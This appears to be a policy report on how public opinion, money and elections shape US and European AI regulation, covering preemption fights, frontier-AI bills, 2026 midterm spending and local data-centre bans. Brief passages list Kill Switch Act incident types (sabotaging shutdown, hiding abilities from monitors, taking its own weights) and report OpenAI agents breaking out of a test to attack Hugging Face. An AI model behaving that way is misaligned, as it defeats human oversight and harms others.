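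Middle-income and affluent people's support for policies had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still do much of what middle-income people wanted. Gilens and Page called this "democracy by coincidence". It would give ordinary citizens no bargaining power, because they would stop getting what they wanted as soon as the affluent changed their minds.

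Few of the affluent people in this study were decision-makers, and the same was true of the "elite" respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. A household needed an income of only about $146,000 to reach the 90th percentile in 2012. Bashir (2015) pointed out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the study's three measures together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes. Changes that neither income group favoured still happened 23% of the time.

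### Who wins when the groups disagree

Bashir also doubted the coefficient of 0.03, because regression has trouble separating two measures that move together so closely. He generated artificial data in which middle-income people had substantial influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4. A similar regression estimated their influence at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the data sets he generated, an unusual subset in which policy followed middle-income preferences weakly. When Gilens removed this filter and corrected another problem, fewer than 1% of trials gave a near-zero result. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against the original study.

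A simpler test is to count how often each group got its way. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 89.6% of the 1,779 proposals and disagreed on only 185.

| Who favoured the proposal | Proposals | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle but not the rich | 78 | 20 | 58 |
| The rich but not the middle | 107 | 40 | 67 |

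When the rich and the middle disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. This contradicts the claim that the middle generally lose such disagreements.

But it does not show that the middle had much influence. Every disagreement has one winner, so each side would win about half if officials decided by coin toss. The middle also had an advantage, because they more often wanted no change and most proposals fail. If all 185 proposals had had the same 32% chance of passing, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. The rich therefore did somewhat better than chance. Proposals that only they favoured passed 37% of the time, against 26% for those that only the middle favoured.

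Branham and colleagues also help explain why the regression made the rich look so much stronger. Even when majorities of both groups wanted the same thing, a proposal was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the rich were keener on it than the middle class, a difference that doesn't show up when only majorities are counted.

Peter Enns argues that the dispute concerns very few decisions. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he found that policy was about where it would have been if officials had represented the middle and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups' levels of support differed. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens replied that such coincidence was not enough, and found that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered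 that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different, or 1.1% of all proposals.

Twenty outcomes could still matter a great deal if one were a major tax law or a national law that stopped states from regulating AI.

More recently, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argued that studying only the proposals on which income groups differ creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. For example, suppose equal numbers of proposals fall into these four rows:

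| Which group is keener | Middle-income support | High-income support | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The middle | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The middle | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Whichever group is keener on a proposal, it is more likely to pass when more middle-income people support it. But when the four rows are combined, 40% of proposals pass at every level of middle-income support, so the middle seem not to matter. The combined figures can therefore hide a real match between policy and what the middle want. However, the same numbers would arise if officials listened only to the rich, since the chance of passing always rises with high-income support. Simpson's paradox therefore gives more reason to doubt that policy is unrelated to what the middle want than to believe that their support causes proposals to pass.

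Party may matter more than income. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 US Senate votes and found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent, because senators tended to side with their party's voters when those voters and the affluent disagreed. This is a problem for citizens who want AI regulated. Republican and Democratic voters largely agree on the issue, so if neither party acts, voters cannot get a different policy by switching parties.

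None of these studies measured the influence of the people who run AI companies. Strength In Numbers, a newsletter on public opinion, summarised Enns's work as showing that most groups, excluding the super-rich, want the same things. If the main disagreement over AI is between the public and companies, the coefficient for interest groups is more relevant than the one for affluent citizens. Bashir noted that business groups seemed more influential than mass-membership groups, but that the two had roughly equal influence after Gilens and Page adjusted for the number of groups of each kind. Citizens who overcome the difficulty of organising may therefore be able to compete with businesses.

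### Evidence from Europe

*Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (Wouter Schakel, 2021) examined about 300 policy proposals from 1979 to 2012 and found that Dutch policy also responded much more strongly to people with high incomes than to people with middle or low ones. Campaigns cost much less in most European countries than in the United States, which might be expected to weaken the link between income and policy.

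Donations are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Highly educated politicians may share the views of people like themselves, and richer citizens vote more. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, 2024) compares many European countries and reaches the milder conclusion in its title.

### What donors get

Polls and policy outcomes can't show how money might buy influence, because companies and donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with a field experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had donated to campaigns. It told randomly chosen offices that these people were donors and described them to the others only as constituents.

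Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Kalla and Broockman's experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote, and a legislator may listen to a donor and then do what she had already planned. Access probably matters most when she has no firm view and her voters are not watching, as would be true of many technical questions about AI.

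### Quiet politics

Pollsters ask mainly about issues that have already reached the public, so studies based on polls miss many of the decisions that companies care about most. Pepper Culpepper studied one such subject, the rules on hostile corporate takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid little attention.

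Culpepper explains business influence by voters' inattention, without relying on officials' fear of losing investment. When few voters care about an issue, a politician gains nothing by mastering it and tends to defer to managers, who know the details. Managers can also lobby without opposition, and officials often leave the decision to committees where business is well represented. When voters start to pay attention, politicians can win support by opposing business, and lobbying becomes less effective.

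For example, suppose a legislator believes that opposing AI companies would lose her 1% of the vote, because they would fund her opponent. If only 0.3% of voters would switch to her over AI, she sides with the companies. If an accident raises that share to 2%, she changes sides, even though the companies are as rich as before and polls may show no change in support for regulation. A large majority in favour of safety rules can therefore have no effect for years and then suddenly have one.

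Voters pay attention to particular disputes rather than to AI as a whole. Culpepper's theory predicts that companies will lose more often over data centres, which anger people living nearby, than over how much computing a developer can use before safety rules apply. Few voters will have an opinion on that threshold, though it could determine which models have to be tested. Companies may also make up for public defeats by privately influencing the definitions in a popular bill or the guidance that officials write after it passes.

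A frightening incident could make training itself a public issue. Even then, AI companies might keep more influence than the managers Culpepper studied, because they know far more about their unreleased models than any legislator does and can claim that a proposed test is impossible. Public attention gives officials a reason to resist the companies, but officials still need independent experts to tell them when such a claim is false.

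### AI and work in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026) measures how far politicians have taken up AI as a public issue, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched for words related to AI and automation, found 19,411 speeches, and used an AI model to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology with work. Without being told the speaker's party, the model also recorded whether each speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done about it.

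Chueri and Törnberg compared the model's choices with a person's on 538 speeches. The model and the person agreed on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8% of them. Agreement fell to 85.8% on 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

AI and work accounted for only about 0.6% of speeches in early 2026, though this was three times the share in 2023. The responses that speakers proposed were:

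| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Helping people and firms adopt AI, and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

Politicians are already arguing about how quickly and on what terms AI should enter the workplace, rather than waiting to compensate people who lose their jobs. Most want to speed up its adoption. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right mainly saw AI as an opportunity, while about nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but still leaned towards adoption.

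The 21.8% overstates the demand for slower AI. The largest share of those speeches, 36%, concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, and another 24% favoured regulation designed to be compatible with innovation. Only 13% dealt with subjects such as human oversight and the use of algorithms to manage staff. Speakers who wanted to restrict AI at work were usually talking about its deployment rather than its development. The study also excluded speeches that did not mention work, even if they called for developers to delay training because of catastrophic risk, so it cannot show how often parliaments discuss the pace of frontier development.

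The speeches seem more favourable to AI than the public is. For example, American speakers leaned strongly towards seeing AI as an opportunity, while most American voters want significant regulation. Chueri and Törnberg caution that they cannot establish a gap in representation, because surveys of the public cover different countries and periods. Their data also end three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

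Parties in government were more enthusiastic about adopting AI than parties in opposition, even after the researchers controlled for ideology. This may be because ministers have to answer for economic growth. If so, an opposition party that promises to restrain AI could become less willing to do so once in office.

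## Election and legislative records: what votes and money have changed in AI law

AI companies' clearest political defeat in the United States so far has been over preemption. Since July 2025, Congress has repeatedly failed to override state AI laws, although the companies and the White House wanted it to. But by early December 2026, it had not passed a comprehensive AI law either. The main state laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose what they are doing but do not give officials the power to stop them.

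### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates senators' opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. State officials also had their own reason to fight it, because it would have taken away their powers. The vote is therefore good evidence that preemption was unpopular among politicians, but weaker evidence that public pressure made them reject it.

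*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. On 11 December, President Trump acted without Congress and signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this objection to each of the administration's moves.

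The administration may still have weakened some state laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices. Butler's group said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

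In Utah, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. Four months later Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters evidently did not reject him for defying the White House on AI, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

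Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, 131 of which were enacted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which the group's president, Matt Schruers, said that conflicting rules were especially expensive for small businesses. Fiefia agreed that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control over matters such as children's safety and fraud. For citizens who want safer development, whether national rules would be weaker than the state rules they replaced matters more than which government writes them.

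In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

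Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft federal bill. Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Two hundred and three state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

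Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have barred states from placing new duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, about two weeks after the Democrats won Congress, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could give them 3 days but not 30.

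The election probably helped cause this change. In July Trahan needed Republican support to get a bill through the House, but from January she will not, so she has a better alternative to compromise. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

### What the laws require of developers

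California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

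SB 53 partly solves the commitment problem by making a company follow its own plan. But the company can change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law could not have held Anthropic to its abandoned pledge to pause.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Illinois has a closely related law, SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which lists all three laws as targets of the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause.

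The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 let developers choose to have a state-approved private body certify their models. A developer sued over harm from a certified model could use the certificate in its defence. This would give companies a reason to accept inspection, but it would also weaken liability as a reason for caution.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test these models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company if it refuses. A developer could leave Europe and keep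 training models in the United States, but it would lose its European customers.

The US government has already taken powerful models off the market without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order because officials thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. The order led to both models going offline. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, described this as improvising with a "blunt trade instrument". The department lifted the restrictions later that month, and the public had no say in either decision.

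By contrast, the White House accord of 29 September relies entirely on the companies' cooperation. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

### Two bills that would let officials stop a model

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". To count as catastrophic, the risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

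Officials could therefore stop training, but only in an emergency. A developer might spend years building more capable models without any one of them posing an imminent danger, even if the process as a whole made disaster more likely. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which might prevent another improvised order like the one in June.

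The bill's rules for independent assessors could matter more in ordinary times. The largest developers would have to hire an assessor to judge whether they had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remained. This judgment resembles society's decision in the earlier numerical example. Assessors might be reluctant to disappoint the developers who hire them. A federal watchdog would report each year on whether the assessors were independent enough.

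The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. According to the text in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), such an incident could be:

- sabotage of an instruction to shut the system down;
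- unintended behaviour that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from the people monitoring it;
- a loss of control, such as a system obtaining its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from them. A model that a developer used only internally might therefore not be covered. The attack on Hugging Face might not be covered either, because the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A court would have to decide whether that exclusion still applied once the agents had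 broken out of the test.

*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026) cites critics who considered the bill a hasty reaction to that attack. But its text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the sponsors had at least drafted it by then. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the better objection that officials were more likely to misuse the power than to stop a rogue system with it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic lends his worry some support. A company could appeal against a shutdown order but would have to obey it during the appeal.

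The House's official record lists the Kill Switch Act as introduced on 23 July. As of September, the FRONTIER Act had only been referred to committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before this Congress ends in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can officials stop release or use? | Can officials stop training? |
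|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, on the European market | No |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not law | Yes, after a serious incident | Not expressly |

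### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over these laws in the November 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light national regulation, and the other, Public First, wanted stricter rules. Leading the Future's donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

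With two of the races still undecided, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed (85%) had won seats in Congress. Its rival, Public First, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won.

These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance, about 41 of the 48 will win on average even if the group's money changes nothing.

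A group can have a lower win rate but a bigger effect if its candidates started with worse chances. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 45% chance of winning without its help, seven or eight should have won, and ten did. Even so, luck alone would produce ten or more wins nearly one time in five. Measuring the effect of the money would require a good estimate of each candidate's chances before the group spent it.

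Backing likely winners can still make sense, since donors get easier access to officials. A group that wants to block regulation also needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it, because a bill has to get through both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. But spending on a candidate does not guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

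Spending on this scale can also fail to save a candidate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, although a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the race. The AI groups also spent far less than Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the election.

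By September Public First's main fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News found in federal records, so the contest was not simply between citizens and AI companies. Anthropic may sincerely want safety rules, but it could also benefit from rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. Its money may not have paid directly for campaigning, since its donations "can't be used to influence elections", according to a headline in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Even so, Public First's victories are weak evidence of what citizens could achieve without a developer's support.

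### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a safely Democratic district of Manhattan, promising mandatory safety testing of frontier models. He was the first candidate that Leading the Future opposed. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted.

Groups that favoured AI safety spent more than twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent against him, which makes it harder to conclude that the industry bought his defeat.

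| Spender | Whom it helped | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lasher, by opposing Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and safety advocates | Bores | $2.5 million |

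Counting Bloomberg's money, the two sides were roughly level, at about $18 million for Lasher and $19 million for Bores. NDTV Profit later put Public First's share at $15 million. Lasher was also endorsed by Hochul and Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat after more than thirty years in Congress. Either endorsement could matter more to a Democratic primary voter than another television ad.

Bores did better than expected. Kalshi, a betting market, put his chance of winning at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and at 31% the day before the vote. Transformer noted that the attacks had attracted national attention and much favourable coverage. They also drew in the money that supported him. But his chances might have improved anyway as voters got to know him, so nobody can say whether the attacks cost him votes on balance.

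The result is also poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and for accepting donations from its employees. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from AI companies on either side.

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening other politicians. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry, had spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and many people credited it with making Congress friendlier to crypto. If a legislator drops a bill because she remembers what happened to Bores, the money has worked without changing any votes in her district, and election results won't show its effect.

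But such threats can become less effective. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 after campaigning partly on voters' unease about data centres. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The RAISE Act remained law.

### What the Democratic victory can be credited with

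The Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. They gained six governorships for a total of 30, their first majority of governorships since 2011. Many of their candidates, including Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had campaigned against data centres or the technology industry.

Democratic candidates who attacked data centres may have won for other reasons. Their party gained almost everywhere, and voters told pollsters they cared most about the economy, although more than half in NBC News' exit poll said data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Suppose these candidates did eight points better than the party had done in the same places two years earlier. If other Democrats improved by the same amount, the attacks gained them nothing, even if each winner sincerely believed otherwise. A fair comparison would also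 have to match similar districts, because candidates are most likely to raise the issue where data centres are already unpopular.

The same difficulty applies to Graham's defeat. Brad Carson, who leads Public First with a former Republican congressman, told Miller and colleagues that it showed "being pro-data center can't help you". But Graham lost in a year when Republicans were losing across the country, and Carson has an interest in claiming credit for his cause.

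Politicians may act on this explanation even if it is wrong. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be far more afraid of voters on this issue than of the industry's money. If enough members believe voters are the bigger threat, the election has given the public more influence, whether or not AI decided any race. That belief may fade if a candidate with the same message loses in 2028.

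The election also put people with experience writing AI laws into Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law, won House seats with Public First's help. They could influence more than their own two votes, because few other members know the subject well enough to challenge what companies tell them.

### Plans for the new Congress

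Democrats have so far announced more investigations than laws. According to Lau and colleagues, the investigations include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Committees can demand documents and make executives testify under oath, which could reveal how developers decide whether a model is safe, but they cannot order a company to stop training one.

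Democrats have not settled who will write their AI laws. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own powers. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, is one of its three chairs.

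Any new law will need Republican votes. Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Congress could override a Trump veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump opposes slowing AI down, so he would likely veto any bill that would clearly do so.

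The same obstacles protect state laws from preemption, and states may now act faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Most of these states are not home to a frontier developer, but a state can set conditions on selling a model to its residents. Leaving a large market such as Texas would be expensive for a developer.

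Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act comes closest of any proposal to regulating the pace of development. Politico reported that it would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Officials would learn how quickly this was happening, but the requirement would not itself slow it. Amodei went further in November, proposing speed limits on the same work.

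## Local records: what votes against data centres have changed

While Congress debates AI laws, towns and counties have been refusing to host data centres. In 2026 American voters restricted them in almost every local ballot on the subject. So far, local bans seem to have delayed only a few per cent of the computing capacity due to open in 2027. The ballots were also about land, electricity and water rather than how companies train or test their models.

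Local votes give citizens bargaining power over AI development because training a frontier model requires data centres, which need land, electricity and permits. Local councils in the United States usually control zoning, while state regulators and utilities control most of the electricity supply. Companies describe a data centre's size by the power it can draw. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The other anti-data center movement* (2026), 100 megawatts could meet a small city's peak demand, and the average American data centre may need more than 600 by 2030.

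### What local governments can do

A council usually has to rezone farmland before a company can build a data centre on it, so the council can stop a project by refusing. A moratorium stops officials from accepting new applications for a set period, often while they write permanent rules. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium, one of the first (KBIA, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, 2026).

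Other places limit the size of data centres. The usual limit in the Midwest is 25 megawatts, which roughly separates an ordinary data centre from the huge campuses that worry people most, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Critics doubt that the figure has a clear technical basis. Training one model across many small sites is harder than serving customers from them, so if enough places adopted such limits, they could restrict development more than deployment. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their largest sites face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*.

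Some towns give voters the final say. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure that requires voters to approve tax incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state and local policy. States set most electricity rules, which can require a data centre to pay for the power lines it needs or commit to buying power for many years.

### Counting the votes

Reports of the number of local measures on the ballot on 3 November range from 41 to 46. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 47 measures for the year up to 13 November, 46 of which limited data centres (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Common Dreams reports that voters had decided six measures before election day, which leaves 41 of Ballotpedia's 47 for 3 November. The National Law Review also reports 41, in ten states, with 40 going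 against the industry.

The higher figures come from other trackers. Redbud Consulting listed 44 measures beforehand and at least 45 afterwards, and another tracker listed 46. The counts probably differ because the trackers include different zoning and advisory questions, but the overall result is the same under each. The news site Truthout gave 13 states instead of ten. It may have counted the whole year, since Michigan, New Hampshire and Arkansas voted on other dates.

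No state voted to ban data centres. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, suggests that ten did, but the article describes local measures. Ballotpedia News found only two proposals for statewide votes, one in Massachusetts and one in Ohio, where campaigners postponed theirs until 2027.

Many of the local measures were partial bans, temporary pauses or advisory votes. Truthout counted bans in 11 Ohio municipalities, but most of the Ohio proposals that Common Dreams listed would still allow data centres below 25 megawatts. Hubbard, Ohio, banned all new data centres with 77% of the vote, and Urbana banned all but certain small ones with 76%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Several Maine towns considered only temporary pauses. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed new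 facilities, but the vote was advisory, so the city can ignore the result.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that more than half of the November measures began with citizens rather than officials. In Ottawa, Kansas, residents gathered signatures for a ten-year ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. When the city commission took no action, two residents sued, and a judge ordered a vote in October. The ban won with 72%. The vote stopped only future projects, because the city had already ended its contract with the only developer, which had failed to submit the required agreements (O’Shea Becker, *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*).

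The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure to require independent reviews and public hearings for large projects by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have applied to the data centre Applied Digital was already building there. One councillor told The Straits Times (*US midterms*) that the company might have responded to the measure by removing its site from the town's boundaries, which would have deprived the town of the tax revenue. The measure's organiser blamed its defeat on opposition from officials and the ballot wording.

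On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer. About 65% of roughly 1,000 voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre, with a 65% cut in property tax for 30 years. The company, not the town, must repay the bonds. Debra Hobbs, who helped get the question on the ballot and had wanted the town to renegotiate, thought the developer's local spending, including $150,000 for the school district, had won people over, according to WKNO's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Construction had started months earlier, so voters could threaten to withhold the financial help but had no direct vote on the building.

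Including Clarksville's two measures, 46 of the year's 49 results were restrictive. Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a moratorium on 8 December. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on whether to ban large data centres on 15 December, after more than 700 residents signed a petition. A company has proposed a $3.4 billion project there, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

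Voters have also removed local officials. The mayor of Cave City, Kentucky, opposed a moratorium that his council passed four to one, and a councillor who voted for it beat him by a wide margin in November. The only councillor to vote against it lost his seat too. But WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026) reported that the developer sued over the moratorium, so a town may have to pay to defend a popular decision.

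### Who opposes data centres, and why

Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, according to Truthout. Quinnipiac put opposition at 72% in September. An August survey of 1,000 adults, reported by Talking Points Memo, found 65% opposed, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. In Ohio, where data centres are common, an October poll by Ohio Northern University found only 55% opposed, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*.

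These majorities are poor evidence of a mandate on AI safety. Respondents in the August survey mentioned the environment about twice as often as distrust of AI, while 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. The ballot measures reflect the same local concerns. A 25-megawatt limit, for example, applies equally to a data centre that trains frontier models and one that streams films.

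Still, some opponents do care about safety. One respondent in August wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". The AI Policy Institute's respondents were also less keen on a local ban when they could have AI safety rules instead. People worried about AI may vote against a data centre because it is the only part of the industry on their ballot. Election results don't show which voters had this reason and which disliked the noise.

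A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March would stop the construction of new data centres across the country until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Citizens would then be withholding land and electricity until they got safety rules. A town has much less scope to demand such rules, because zoning generally covers how a company uses its land rather than what its software can do.

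### How much capacity the bans delay

The number of local bans is uncertain. In August, Interconnected's *fear of ai bubble could pop the bubble* counted 183 active moratoriums, while TNW's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* put the number of bans above 500. Which projects the bans affect matters more for the pace of AI development than how many bans there are.

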